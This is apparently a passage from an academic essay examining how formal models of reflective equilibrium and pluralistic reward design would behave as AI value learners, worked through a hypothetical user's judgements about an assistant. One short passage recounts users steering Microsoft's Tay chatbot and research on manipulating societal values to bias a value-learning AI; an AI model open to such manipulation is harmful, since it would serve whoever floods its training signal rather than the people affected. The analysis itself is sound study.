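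P and Q could also talk to each other before either reaches a conclusion. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky favoured something like this in his proposal that an AI should follow what humanity would want if people knew more and had grown up further together. He hoped that social contact would make people nicer. Seth Baum doubts it, because groups are prone to groupthink and to favouring their own members, and much of the best moral philosophy came from people who worked mostly alone. Freivogel's simulated agents never interact, but he suggests that real people who discovered such a disagreement would have reason to revise their views again. P might well do so after hearing about Q's father, since P rejects s6 only because a principle implies it.

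Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested a form of separate reflection with real people. Their system learns a reward model for each person, a program that judges whether an AI's behaviour fits that person's values. The user names a value, such as respect, watches a few varied episodes of an agent's behaviour, and explains whether each one shows it. A language model then guesses which features the user relies on and suggests others. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), a user who cares whether the agent stays in its own orchard might also consider whether it picks up rubbish. The user responds, may reassess the first episodes, and finally judges the episode the system is least certain about. The whole conversation becomes the prompt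 for a language model that judges new episodes. Users do move between cases and general features, but unlike in the formal model, nothing forces their views into a consistent theory.

In the first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo judged whether an agent picking apples on a small grid behaved respectfully towards its neighbours. In the second, 9 people judged what a self-driving car should do when every option harms someone. Each participant talked to the system and then labelled 50 scenarios. Blair and colleagues tested the reward models on held-out labels. For comparison, they used a similar system without the reflective dialogue. They also trained small neural networks on up to 30 labels per person, either separately for each participant or on everyone's labels together.

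| | Respect (21 people) | Car dilemmas (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| With reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Without reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network, one per person | 59% | 79% |
| Neural network, everyone together | 48% | 77% |

On respect, the network trained on everyone's judgements did no better than guessing, which gives a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent, even though it had 21 times as much data as each personal network. Agreement between participants was only fair, at 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In conversation they used 12 different features to decide what was respectful, and only one pair of people used the same set. On the car dilemmas, where agreement was higher at 0.46, merging people's judgements barely reduced accuracy. So the case for treating people separately depends on how much they differ, which a designer may not know in advance.

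The gains from reflection look real, but participants labelled their scenarios after the dialogue, so the accuracy figures measure how well each model matched their values once the system had made its suggestions. In interviews, several participants said these suggestions had changed their idea of respect. The studies also used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, and a small, fairly uniform group of people. Blair and colleagues leave open how to combine the personal reward models into one.

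### Numbers, strength and flat contradictions

A designer who merges people's judgements before running the base model loses most of the information about who holds them. The initial commitments form a set, and a sentence is either in the set or not. If a thousand people agree with Q and one person agrees with P, the merged set still contains the same five judgements, so {s1} and {s2} still tie. The random draw then has an even chance of picking the lone climber's principle.

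Beisbart and colleagues say that weights for individual commitments would be easy to add. Counting s6 twice when the program scores faithfulness would be enough to make {s2} win. Weights could stand for numbers of people as well as for strength of feeling, so the designer would have to decide how a thousand mild opinions compare with ten passionate ones. Baum points out that such comparisons fail when people hold values that they refuse to trade at all. One person may think that nobody must ever pollute heavily, and another that nobody must ever restrict how people drive. If both views have infinite strength, the sum has no answer, and if the designer caps them, the result misrepresents both people.

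Outright disagreement between people causes a further problem, because the model does not allow accepting both a sentence and its negation. Suppose another person, R, joins P and Q and thinks the assistant should place the bet, since adults may do as they like with their own money. The merged set would then contain both s6 and not-s6, so the designer has to resolve the dispute before the program can run.

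- If the designer keeps s6, perhaps because more people hold it, {s1} and {s2} tie as before.
- If the designer keeps not-s6, {s1} wins.
- If the designer removes both, {s1} also wins, because s6 no longer counts against it.

Here, removing both sides of the dispute gives R everything that R wanted, although it looks neutral. It would do so even if a thousand people held s6 and only R disagreed.

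A group of users gained influence over Microsoft's chatbot Tay through an aggregation rule that nobody had thought about. According to Baum, Tay learned from everyone who interacted with it, so the people who wrote to it most often influenced it most, and they taught it obscenities that many others did not want. In a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024), he considers people who might deliberately manipulate a society's values to bias an AI that learns those values.

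### Which sentences and implications go into the pool

Even if everyone agreed on standing, filters and merging, the designer would still have to write the sentence pool. Freivogel and Cacean's technical report, *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, found that the behaviour of the model and its variants depends crucially on the pool's size, among other settings. It drew no general conclusion about which variant performs best.

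The implications matter as much as the sentences. In Maria's pool, the welfare principle, s2, has no implication for the diary judgement, s3. If a psychologist persuades the designer that people generally do better when their diaries stay private, the designer adds the implication from s2 to s3. {s2} then keeps four of Maria's five judgements and wins with a score of about 0.998. If instead a doctor, thinking of frail patients, persuades the designer to delete the implication from s2 to s5, {s2} keeps only two of her judgements and {s1} wins. Maria's views are the same in both cases, but her principle changed because an expert changed the designer's mind about a matter of fact.

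The number of questions on each subject has a similar effect. Suppose the designer adds an eighth sentence to the pool:

s8: It is right to keep the user's letters from relatives.

It has the same links as s3, the sentence about the diary, so s1 implies it and s2 leaves it open. As long as nobody asks Maria about the letters, {s1} and {s2} still tie. If somebody does ask, she will surely accept s8, since she has already accepted s3. With N = 8 and each theory matched by exactly its content, the scores become:

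{s1}, which loses s6 and s7: Z = 0.35 + 0.55 + 0.10 × (1 − (2/8)²) ≈ 0.994

{s2}, which loses s3, s4 and s8: Z = 0.35 + 0.55 + 0.10 × (1 − (3/8)²) ≈ 0.986

No other state reaches 0.994, so {s1} is now the only global optimum. The designer learned almost nothing new about Maria from her answer about the letters, but that answer settled the result. A second question about reminders would have settled it the other way. So a questionnaire that covers privacy in more detail than health will tend to produce the result that people believe in following the user's choices, whether or not its author intended this.

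The same weakness exists in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that AI companies use. People compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a program fits a reward function that scores every answer. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that near-duplicate answers can substantially change what the standard version learns, because it ranks answers by their average win rate. An answer's average win rate is how often people prefer it to each of the other answers in the dataset, averaged over those answers.

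For example, suppose 60 of 100 people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, 30 rank them B, C, A, and 10 rank them C, A, B. Then 70 people prefer A to B and 60 prefer A to C, an average of 65 per cent. Only 30 prefer B to A, but 90 prefer B to C, an average of 60 per cent, so A comes first. Now someone adds a reworded copy of C that people cannot tell apart from the original.

A: (70 + 60 + 60) / 3 ≈ 63 per cent

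B: (30 + 90 + 90) / 3 = 70 per cent

B comes first, although nobody has changed their mind. Procaccia and colleagues propose a corrected version that gives an answer less weight the more it resembles other answers in the dataset, and they prove that near-duplicates cannot change its result much. They also tested the standard and corrected versions on answers to a single prompt, using language models instead of human raters. Adding near-duplicates changed the standard version's output significantly more than the corrected version's.

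A designer could use this remedy in reflective equilibrium. If s3 and s8 each carried half the usual penalty, Maria's tie would return. But the remedy requires a measure of how similar two judgements are, and people can disagree about that as well. Someone might argue that the diary and the climb both rest on the right to be left alone, so s3 and s4 should share a single penalty too. In Maria's original pool, that would make {s2} the winner.

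## How much weight simplicity gets against faithfulness

Every result for Maria so far depends on one set of weights: 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. Beisbart and colleagues checked that nearby weights give the same results in their examples. With the same five starting judgements and sentence pool, weights further from these lead Maria to different principles, and some let her keep all five judgements.

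### Why the method needs trade-offs

In each of the following three states, Maria's commitments match her theory exactly. With s1 as her only principle, she loses two of her judgements. If she adds the reminder as a second principle, she loses one. If she turns all five judgements into principles, she loses none. For any two of these states, one has the simpler theory and the other preserves more of her judgements, which Beisbart and colleagues sum up as "no RE without trade-offs", where RE is reflective equilibrium. A program cannot rank the states until someone specifies how many lost judgements a simpler theory is worth.

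Setting one of the weights to zero doesn't help. If faithfulness has zero weight, any theory with a single principle gets a perfect score, as long as Maria believes exactly what it implies. Each of the 14 sentences in her pool, counting negations, gives a global optimum. In one optimum, her only principle is that it is not right to give the user a true test result. If account has zero weight, she keeps her five judgements and the program pairs them with any single principle, related or not. If systematicity has zero weight, her best theory is a list of the judgements she started with.

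Beisbart and colleagues describe three ways to settle the weights, without choosing between them. One possibility is that the method itself requires particular weights, or a narrow range of them. Philosophers could look for these by checking which weights produce the results that defenders of reflective equilibrium have always expected. That would make the method definite, but it would also tune a value learner to philosophers' expectations of what is plausible.

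Alternatively, the weights could depend on the topic and context. Perhaps a tax code should have few principles because thousands of officials must apply it consistently, while the duties of friendship can be less systematic. The designer would then need another rule for setting the weights for each topic, and an assistant's work covers many topics.

The choice of weights could also be left to whoever is doing the reflecting. The method would then fit many of the ways people actually change their minds, but Beisbart and colleagues admit that it would give little specific advice and might seem arbitrary. It is also unclear who would choose in a value learner. Maria has probably never asked herself how many judgements she would give up to avoid a second principle, and if nobody asks her, the system will use the default weights in its code.

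Some old disputes about reflective equilibrium depend on the same weights. The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that the method is too conservative because it leaves people close to the views they started with. Beisbart and colleagues reply that how conservative it is depends on the weight given to faithfulness, and that much of the debate was therefore premature.

### Maria's judgements at three settings

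The table gives the three states' scores at three settings. By symmetry, {s2} scores the same as {s1}, and {s2, s3} the same as {s1, s7}.

| Weights | {s1} | {s1, s7} | {s3, s4, s5, s6, s7} | What Maria gives up in the best state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.35, 0.55, 0.10) | 0.992 | 0.987 | 0.820 | one judgement reversed, one dropped |
| (0.55, 0.20, 0.25) | 0.980 | 0.991 | 0.935 | one judgement reversed |
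| (0.60, 0.02, 0.38) | 0.969 | 0.992 | 0.993 | nothing |

At weights (0.55, 0.20, 0.25), Maria has two principles, and two pairs are tied. With {s1, s7}, the assistant follows the user's choices and gives medicine reminders, but it places the ruinous bet. With {s2, s3}, it serves the user's welfare and keeps the diary private, but it won't help with the climb. At (0.60, 0.02, 0.38), she keeps all five judgements, each as its own principle, and there is no tie. The assistant then refuses the bet and helps with the climb.

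The points at which the result changes follow from what each state loses compared with a perfect score of 1:

one principle: αF × 4/49

two principles: αS × 1/49 + αF × 1/49

five principles: αS × 16/49

One principle scores better than two when systematicity weighs more than 3 times as much as faithfulness (αS > 3αF). Five principles score better than two when it weighs less than one fifteenth as much (αS < αF/15). Between these thresholds, Maria ends up with two principles. Beisbart and colleagues prove that if several settings of the weights give the same global optima, so does every weighted average of them. Each result therefore occupies a single unbroken region of weights, which makes it practical to test a whole range.

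These thresholds hold only if account has enough weight to keep Maria's commitments in line with her theory. For the one-principle result, it has to weigh more than 3 times as much as faithfulness. The published weights only just meet this condition, since account weighs 0.35 and has to exceed 0.30. For the two-principle result, account has to weigh more than each of the other two. At (0.30, 0.55, 0.15), for example, Maria adopts s1 but keeps one of the two judgements she would have to give up to match it. She either keeps the reminder, which s1 does not explain, or keeps refusing the bet, which s1 contradicts. The two options score the same.

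The five-principle theory can win only if systematicity weighs less than one fifteenth of faithfulness and less than one fifteenth of account. Since the three weights add up to 1, systematicity must weigh less than 1/31, or about 0.03. Freivogel and Cacean tried 36 combinations of weights in their simulations and gave every measure at least 0.1, so none of their settings would have let Maria keep her five judgements as five principles. A defender of the method could reply that a weight of 0.03 hardly counts as looking for principles. That may be right, but a designer who rules out such low weights comes close to siding against the pluralist in ethics.

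### The shape of the penalty

The weights are the most visible settings, but other numbers in the formulas also affect how much simplicity counts against faithfulness. One is the exponent in G(x) = 1 − x². With the weights at (0.55, 0.25, 0.20), changing the exponent from 2 to 1, which makes the function linear, changes Maria's result from two principles to one.

| Theory, with matching commitments | Z with the square | Z with the straight line |
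|---|---|---|
| {s1} | 0.984 | 0.943 |
| {s1, s7} | 0.991 | 0.936 |
| {s3, s4, s5, s6, s7} | 0.918 | 0.857 |

With a squared penalty, a second lost judgement adds 3 times as much as the first. The {s1} state has two lost judgements, while the two-principle state has one lost judgement and one extra principle, so its losses are spread over two measures. With a linear penalty, each further loss on a measure adds the same amount, so spreading losses brings no advantage.

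This moves the thresholds a long way. In the linear version, Maria has one principle when systematicity weighs more than faithfulness, and five when it weighs less than a third as much. A designer who likes compromises between values should therefore prefer the squared version, but a reader couldn't see that preference from the three weights alone.

In *The Tipping Line of Linear Model Variants*, an appendix to their technical report, Freivogel and Cacean prove that the linear version's behaviour also changes abruptly where account and faithfulness have equal weights. Every global optimum is a full equilibrium if account weighs more, and preserves all of the initial commitments if faithfulness weighs more.

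The proof considers each sentence separately. Suppose Maria's theory contradicts one of her judgements. Changing the judgement to fit the theory removes an account penalty of 1 and adds a faithfulness penalty of at most 1. In the linear version, her other commitments don't affect this comparison, so the larger weight always decides the outcome. In the quadratic version, the effect of one more mismatch depends on how many there already are, and the share of full equilibria changes gradually with the weights. The results for the linear version also hold for fixed points, even if the program can change only one sentence per step.

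Whether Maria's judgements end up agreeing with her principle depends on which side of the boundary the weights fall. In the linear version at (0.35, 0.40, 0.25), she adopts s1 or s2 and revises her judgements to match. If the weights of account and faithfulness are swapped, she still adopts s1 or s2 but keeps all five judgements, including one that her new principle contradicts. If she adopts s1, her theory implies that the assistant should place the bet, but she remains convinced that it should refuse.

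On that side of the line, the model never resolves an initial contradiction. Someone who starts out accepting both the welfare principle and the judgement about the climb will still accept both at the end. This would be a serious fault in a synthesis step, which is there to resolve conflicting judgements.

### The small penalty for missing views

Account also includes a penalty of 0.3 for each sentence that the theory implies but Maria has no view on. Under s1, she has to give up her judgement that the assistant should refuse the bet. Faithfulness is the same whether she drops the judgement or reverses it, but dropping it would leave her with the 0.3 penalty for having no view. She therefore comes to believe that the assistant should place the bet.

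At the published weights, any positive number would lead to the same final state, so the lack of an argument for exactly 0.3 doesn't affect the result here. With zero, Maria would have 16 global optima instead of 2, because she could accept or ignore several consequences of her theory without penalty. In half of those 16 optima, she would have no view on the judgement that her principle contradicts.

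The equal penalty for dropping a judgement and reversing it matters more. When Freivogel measures how similar two people's positions are, he counts a contradiction twice as heavily as a sentence on which only one of them has a view, because a contradiction seems a bigger difference. If faithfulness followed the same rule, Maria would still adopt s1 or s2 at the published weights, but the best state under s1 would leave her with no view on the bet instead of reversing her judgement. Having no view would score 0.991, and reversing would score 0.982. Her theory would still imply placing the bet, so the designer would have to decide whether the assistant acts on her principles or her commitments.

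### Counting principles

The model measures simplicity by counting principles, and any theory with exactly one principle gets a perfect score for systematicity. Such theories dominated the results of Freivogel and Cacean's simulations. *Extreme Values for Account, Systematicity, and Faithfulness*, a chapter of their report, gives the share of global optima with a perfect score on each measure, across all the weights they tried.

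| Perfect score on | With the square | With the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Account | 12% | 27% |
| Systematicity | 73% | 88% |
| Faithfulness | 11% | 29% |

Freivogel and Cacean suspect that the perfect score for every single-principle theory is partly responsible, but they leave a full explanation to later work.

The chapter also reports that perfect systematicity becomes more common as the weight of account falls, even when systematicity weighs little. The program can then pick a simple theory largely regardless of what the person believes. Maria's example has the same pattern. She has two principles at (0.55, 0.20, 0.25) but only one at (0.05, 0.20, 0.75), where systematicity has the same weight and she keeps all five judgements. A designer who wants to respect her judgements might well move weight from account to faithfulness, which would preserve them but leave her with a theory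 that describes them less well.

In *Alternative Systematicity Measures*, another appendix, Freivogel and Cacean list six properties that a better measure should have:

- Systematicity rises with how much a theory implies.
- It rises as the number of principles falls.
- Theories that imply nothing beyond their own principles score lower than all others.
- Adding an ad hoc principle, which implies nothing new except itself, does not raise the score.
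- Principles that work together to imply something score higher than principles that work separately.
- A theory scores higher if it implies more when combined with further assumptions.

The original formula has only the second and fourth. It doesn't account for how principles work together, because it uses only the number of principles and the number of sentences they imply.

One alternative counts only what a theory implies beyond its own principles:

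systematicity = (number of sentences in the content − number of principles) / (N − 1)

This is (6 − 1)/6 for {s1} and (7 − 2)/6 for {s1, s7}, which are equal, so adding a second principle about the reminder carries no penalty. At the published weights, {s1, s7} now scores 0.906 and {s1} scores 0.900, so Maria has two principles instead of one.

Freivogel and Cacean count this as a defect of the formula, because the reminder is an ad hoc principle in their sense. Suspicion of such principles is well founded in physics but harder to defend in ethics, because pluralists think some duties stand alone, and a duty that implies nothing beyond itself may still be real.

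Another alternative makes a smaller change. It subtracts 0.1 instead of 1 from the number of principles in the original formula:

systematicity = 1 − ((number of principles − 0.1) / number of sentences in the content)²

This change largely fixes the problem of empty simplicity. At the published weights, the state in which Maria believes only that the assistant should report test results falls from 0.967 to 0.522, while {s1} and {s2} stay at the top with 0.979. The change is well motivated, but it also alters an outcome that had nothing to do with the problem. At (0.55, 0.25, 0.20), it moves Maria from two principles to one, just as the linear penalty does.

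Beisbart and colleagues accept that counting is crude. They note that a theory can also be systematic because its principles classify cases well, and that the wording of each principle affects how simple it is. The model cannot capture this because its sentences have no internal structure. In a value learner built on language, a designer could try to measure the simplicity of the wording directly, but would then have to choose the language and decide what makes one phrase simpler than another.

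### What different weights do across many runs

Maria is a single example, and the model's designers chose its sentence links for their symmetry. Freivogel's robustness checks show how the weights affect results on randomly generated problems. For each of 30 sets of arguments over seven sentences, he ran the model from all 2,186 possible starting positions and counted how many different full equilibria the runs reached. In a separate test, he compared pairs of runs that started from different positions and each led to exactly one full equilibrium, and checked whether both reached the same full equilibrium. The last column of the table gives the number of principles Maria would have at the same weights.

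| Weights | Different end positions (median) | Pairs ending in the same position | Maria's principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.35, 0.55, 0.10) | 16 | 34% | 1 |
| (0.55, 0.35, 0.10) | 22 | 27% | 1 |
| (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | 32 | 31% | 2 |
| (0.55, 0.20, 0.25) | 33 | 24% | 2 |
| (0.46, 0.10, 0.44) | 55 | 15% | 2 |

Between the first and last rows, the number of different end positions more than triples and the share of pairs that agree falls by more than half. Faithfulness seems to matter as well as systematicity. The third and fourth rows have the same weight for systematicity, but agreement is lower where faithfulness weighs more, as one would expect if people keep more of their original differences. The table can't separate the two effects cleanly, because it has only five settings and several weights change at once.

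Freivogel concludes from these checks that the method does not justify just any position, because at every setting the thousands of starting positions lead to a few dozen end positions at most. But a designer who wants people to agree can get more agreement by raising the weight of systematicity, and the extra agreement is not evidence that those people had more in common.

Freivogel took his main weights, (0.55, 0.35, 0.10), from a grid search. He tried settings across the whole range on a separate set of simulations and looked for those at which runs reach full equilibrium. This made sense because he wanted to know whether the best results of reflective equilibrium still disagree. If less-than-ideal results disagreed, defenders of the method could blame the disagreement on their flaws.

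The same criterion would be a weak guide for a value learner. It selects weights that reliably produce a perfect fit between principles and judgements, but a program can reach a perfect fit by discarding whatever doesn't fit. It also doesn't settle how much weight simplicity should get against faithfulness. All three of Maria's settings give her a full equilibrium, whether she ends with one principle, two or five. In the linear version, every setting meets the criterion as long as account weighs more than faithfulness.

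### How much simplicity is worth

The simulations don't show which weights are right, so a designer needs some other reason to care about simplicity. The AI researcher Richard Ngo offers one in his account of value systematisation, in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. He argues that separate rules often leave conflicts unresolved. Someone may think it right to divert a runaway trolley with a lever and wrong to push a person in front of it, while also believing that using a lever instead of one's hands makes no moral difference. Until they systematise their rules, they have no settled way to resolve this conflict, and they may not know exactly what a rule covers, such as what counts as lying.

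Ngo describes the trade-off in much the same terms as the formal model. People can conserve their values, which leaves many cases undefined, or simplify them, which changes some of their original values a great deal. He expects highly capable minds to simplify, because they will notice and correct the parts of their thinking that don't make sense. Leaving cases undefined is also a weakness of Maria's five principles. If someone asks her about the user's letters instead of the diary, the principles don't imply an answer, but s1 does.

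In the discussion of Ngo's account, one critic replied that a drive for simplicity has to be very strong to overpower the values it simplifies, and that the simplest values are no values at all. Such a drive can lead to the {s5} state, in which Maria keeps only one of her five judgements. Another critic pointed out that people can resolve conflicts by adding exceptions instead. Chess players begin with rough rules about what each piece is worth and add more exceptions as they improve. If moral skill develops in the same way, a wiser Maria might have more principles than she started with. Ngo's argument shows that some systematising is useful, but not that the useful amount corresponds to 0.55 rather than 0.20.

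People may also differ in how much they want their morality systematised. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked people in Philadelphia about acts that are disgusting but harm nobody. University students readily gave reasons for their verdicts, while working-class adults a few blocks away were often baffled that anyone would ask why such an act was wrong. This suggests that a designer trained in philosophy is a poor guide to how much simplicity other people would want, although being baffled by the question is not the same as preferring many principles to one.

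Unlike Ngo, Armstrong favours an adequate synthesis over an elegant one. He makes this the aim of his research agenda and warns that searching for elegance could be dangerous if it sacrifices genuine human preferences. In his scheme, a person's wish for a simple moral system is one of her meta-preferences. It is weighted by how much she cares about it and balanced against others, such as the wish to preserve fragile values. He also noticed that the wish for simplicity is itself simple, so a process that favours simple preferences could favour this wish too and become more biased towards simplicity with each round. To prevent this, he starts from a fixed default method that such wishes can modify only in limited ways.

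This is better than a universal weight of 0.55 because it at least takes Maria's view into account. But Armstrong's method needs simplicity too. He acknowledges that a synthesis could agree perfectly with every partial preference a person has and still be useless, because it would give no sensible guidance in new situations. So he uses standard machine-learning techniques to group similar preferences and smooth them into more general ones. Those techniques need a setting for how strongly to smooth, and Maria may have no view on that either.

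## When the adjustment stops

Once the designer has fixed the inputs and the weights, the program still needs a rule for when to stop adjusting. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Norman Daniels gave an informal rule for people, who are done when they no longer feel inclined to revise anything. A program has no such feeling, so the designer has to supply a test. That test can determine whether Maria keeps her judgement about the diary.

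### Why every run ends

Beisbart and colleagues stop the program at a fixed point, and they prove that every run reaches one. The proof depends on the number of states being finite (about 2.5 million for Maria, from 2,187 sets of commitments and 1,164 consistent theories) and on the rule for ties. In a tie the program keeps what it has, so it moves only to something that scores strictly higher and can never return to a state it has left. If it chose at random in every tie, it could keep moving between equally good states.

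The proof that the adjustment stops assumes that the pool of sentences stays the same. It doesn't cover a value learner that adds a sentence whenever Maria mentions something new, because each addition can start the adjustment again.

We can also infer little about the quality of a result from the fact that the run has ended. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, accept that a person may start from judgements that never settle, in which case her reflection has not fully justified anything. The program returns an answer from every starting point, so its designer gets no comparable sign that a result may not be fully justified.

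### Maria's run, step by step

Beisbart and colleagues published the run for Maria's five starting judgements at the weights (0.35, 0.55, 0.10). The theories {s1, s7} and {s2, s3} tied at the first step, and a random draw picked {s2, s3}.

| Step | What changes | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The theory becomes {s2, s3} | 0.948 | 0.980 | 1 | 0.9705 | – |
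| 2 | The commitments follow the theory | 1 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.9867 | 0.0162 |
| 3 | s3 goes as a principle | 0.980 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.9908 | 0.0041 |
| 4 | s3 goes as a commitment | 1 | 1 | 0.918 | 0.9918 | 0.0010 |
| 5 and 6 | Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0.918 | 0.9918 | 0 |

After step 1, Maria's theory contradicts one of her five judgements, because the welfare principle forbids helping with the climb. At step 2 she reverses that judgement, accepts the welfare principle and rejects the principle about choices. Her commitments are now exactly what her theory implies, and nothing she believes conflicts with anything else.

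A person might well stop there, but the program continues because dropping the diary principle, s3, from the theory now raises Z overall. The gain in systematicity adds 0.011, as it would have at step 1. At step 1, however, Maria's judgements still fitted the theory badly, so under the squared penalty the loss in account would have lowered Z by 0.030. At step 3 the fit is perfect, and the loss in account lowers Z by only 0.007.

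Her theory then does not explain her belief that the diary should stay private. At step 4 she gives up that belief, because doing so adds 0.0071 through account and takes away only 0.0061 through faithfulness. She checks for further improvements in two more steps and finds none.

At the end, Maria has no view on whether the assistant should show the diary to relatives, even though no argument against privacy came up. The program made a principle from her belief in privacy, removed the principle to simplify the theory, and then removed the belief because no principle supported it.

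### Stopping when the gains get small

Programmers often stop an optimisation once further steps bring little improvement. If the value learner's designer sets the threshold for this at 0.005, the result depends on exactly how the program applies it.

| Stopping rule | Final theory | Maria's judgement about the diary |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse any step that gains less than 0.005, and stop | {s2, s3} | kept, as a principle |
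| Take such a step, then stop | {s2} | kept, but unexplained |
| Stop when a full round gains less than 0.005 | {s2} | lost |
| Stop when nothing changes | {s2} | lost |

A round is one revision of the theory followed by one revision of the commitments. Steps 3 and 4 each gain less than the threshold, but together they gain 0.0051, which is just above it. A programmer who checks progress after every round instead of every step would therefore remove Maria's belief about the diary, probably without knowing that the choice mattered.

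The threshold's effect also depends on the number of sentences in the pool. The gain at step 3 is the difference between the weights of systematicity and account, divided by the square of the number of sentences, which is 0.20 / 49, or about 0.004. With 25 sentences, dropping one of two principles from a theory that settled all 25 would gain about 0.0003. A threshold that blocks only the final small adjustments in a small pool could end a run in a larger pool while much was still unsettled.

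One argument for stopping early is that nobody can defend the weights precisely enough to justify pursuing such small gains. If the designer moved 0.02 from systematicity to faithfulness, giving (0.35, 0.53, 0.12), the full run would end after step 3 and Maria would keep her judgement about the diary. Removing a firm belief because of such a small difference seems reckless.

On the other hand, a threshold works as a hidden preference for staying close to the starting point. If the designer wants Maria to keep more of her judgements, they can openly give faithfulness a higher weight, which the program then applies to all of her judgements. A threshold instead protects whichever judgements the program hasn't reached yet. It can also leave a conflict unresolved. If the run stopped after step 1, the assistant would have a principle that forbids helping with the climb and an accepted judgement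 that helping is right.

### Holding out for the best state

Rather than settle for any fixed point, a designer could accept only a global optimum or a full equilibrium. Beisbart and colleagues tested how often an ordinary run reaches one. They first did 500 runs on Maria's pool with her weights and random starting positions. They then did another 500 with random weights, using her starting judgements and three similar sets.

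| | Fixed points that were global optima | Share of those that were full equilibria | Full equilibria among all fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting positions | 95% | 75% | about 71% |
| Random weights | 88% | 65% | about 57% |

These figures suggest that ordinary runs seldom miss the best state, but Maria's pool is small and tidy. *Global Optima and Fixed Points*, a chapter of *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, covers many randomly generated sets of arguments and a wide range of weights. About 76 per cent of the original model's fixed points there were global optima. Another chapter, *Full RE States*, reports that only 9 per cent of them were full equilibria, and that this share falls as the pool grows. The difference is probably due in large part to how tidy the 2021 example is, since varying the weights on that example did far less damage.

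Variants that change one sentence at a time do worse, and a value learner with a large pool would probably have to use them. Between 33 and 54 per cent of their fixed points were global optima, depending on the variant and on whether one counts runs or distinct results. The share fell as the pool grew, which the chapter calls worrisome because these variants are meant for large pools.

Such variants are also more likely to use up their budget of time or steps before they settle. According to *General Ensemble Properties*, the original model often revises the commitments only once before it settles. The small-step variants need many more revisions, the number grows with the size of the pool, and more of their runs broke off unfinished. A budget of one round would leave Maria at {s2, s3}, with the diary judgement intact. In a large pool, a budget could stop the program almost anywhere between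 the starting judgements and a fixed point.

The designer may not be able to tell whether a run has reached full equilibrium. Freivogel accepts that with larger pools researchers must give up on identifying full equilibria, because they cannot search every state. Sometimes no full equilibrium exists, as with Maria at (0.30, 0.55, 0.15), and a program set to run until it reached one would never stop.

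The learner may not need to reach a full equilibrium. *Full RE States* points out that a partial one can be satisfactory if the aim is to make up one's mind or understand a subject, or if justification comes in degrees. *Pragmatist reflective equilibrium* (2024) lists right action, reliable understanding and self-improvement among the purposes of moral inquiry. An assistant that has to answer Maria tonight could reasonably stop sooner than a system that is setting its values for years.

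### Judging the result by its end state or by its steps

These standards all describe the state in which a run ends. Beisbart and colleagues distinguish two views of why that state would be justified. On a consequentialist view, the steps are only a means of reaching a state that scores well, and any other method that reached it would do. On a proceduralist view, following the right steps justifies the result, wherever they lead. They lean towards the consequentialist view in their paper and mention that Catherine Elgin tries to avoid the choice.

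A consequentialist designer has no reason to imitate human reflection. The program could score all 2.5 million of Maria's states and pick one of the best, and stopping at {s2, s3} would be a failure to finish. This view lets the designer compare different sets of rules by how often they reach a global optimum, and it avoids some known faults of human reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study in which the order and wording of cases swayed even professional philosophers, and neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect.

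But the score is the designer's formula, so a high score justifies the result only if the formula measures the right things. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon puts more weight on the process, in which people identify their judgements, learn more about them and perhaps change them as they consider principles. Maria does none of this when a program runs in her place. She learns nothing about her belief in privacy when the program drops it at step 4, and if asked why she gave it up, she could only point to the program.

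A proceduralist designer could have the program show Maria each step and continue only if she agrees. She might accept the reversal at step 2, because she can see that the climb conflicts with a concern for welfare, but refuse step 3, because a slightly shorter theory is no reason to stop protecting diaries. The run would then end at {s2, s3} because she refused to continue, which is close to Daniels's informal rule. But with a large pool she would have to answer many questions, and her answers might depend on the order in which the program asked them.

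A mixed standard is also possible. Beisbart and colleagues suggest that the definition of a full equilibrium could include requirements about the process. A state would then need both a high score and an acceptable history, and the designer would have to say what makes a history acceptable.

### Acting on an equilibrium that may not last

Many philosophers would not accept any of these stopping points as final. John Rawls called even firm convictions, such as that racial discrimination is wrong, "provisional fixed points". He meant single beliefs that people hold firm for now, not the state in which a program halts. Freivogel observes that the formal model ends when it meets its stopping condition, whereas wide reflective equilibrium continues. He cites Scanlon and Folke Tersman, who both stress that learning that someone else disagrees can disrupt an equilibrium, so every equilibrium is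 provisional.

Scanlon would not call people's conclusions justified merely because they were well informed and had searched conscientiously. When two people reach different conclusions, he asks where their reasoning diverged. They may have begun with different judgements, revised them differently, or considered different principles. At each of these points, each person should ask whether their own choice was better than the other's or whether they should reconsider it. Tersman (2024), in *Seeking a reflective equilibrium in the face of disagreement*, argues that one cannot assess reflective equilibrium without knowing how its users should respond to disagreement.

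Reopening a question is of limited use if the same settings give the same answer. This could happen with P, the climber, and Q, who looks after a father who gambles. Their separate runs ended with opposite views on the ruinous bet, and P's view came only from the principle s1. Suppose P hears about Q's father and comes to believe that the assistant should refuse the bet. The learner adds this judgement, s6, to P's three original ones and runs again with the same settings, (0.35, 0.55, 0.10). The theory {s1} now loses one judgement and scores about 0.998, while {s2} loses two and scores about 0.992. The program therefore chooses {s1} again and reverses P's new judgement.

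A philosopher can leave a question open for years, but an assistant has to respond when the user asks it to place a bet. Waiting is not neutral, because if the assistant declines on the grounds that its values are still unsettled, the user misses the bet just as they would if it had followed the welfare principle.

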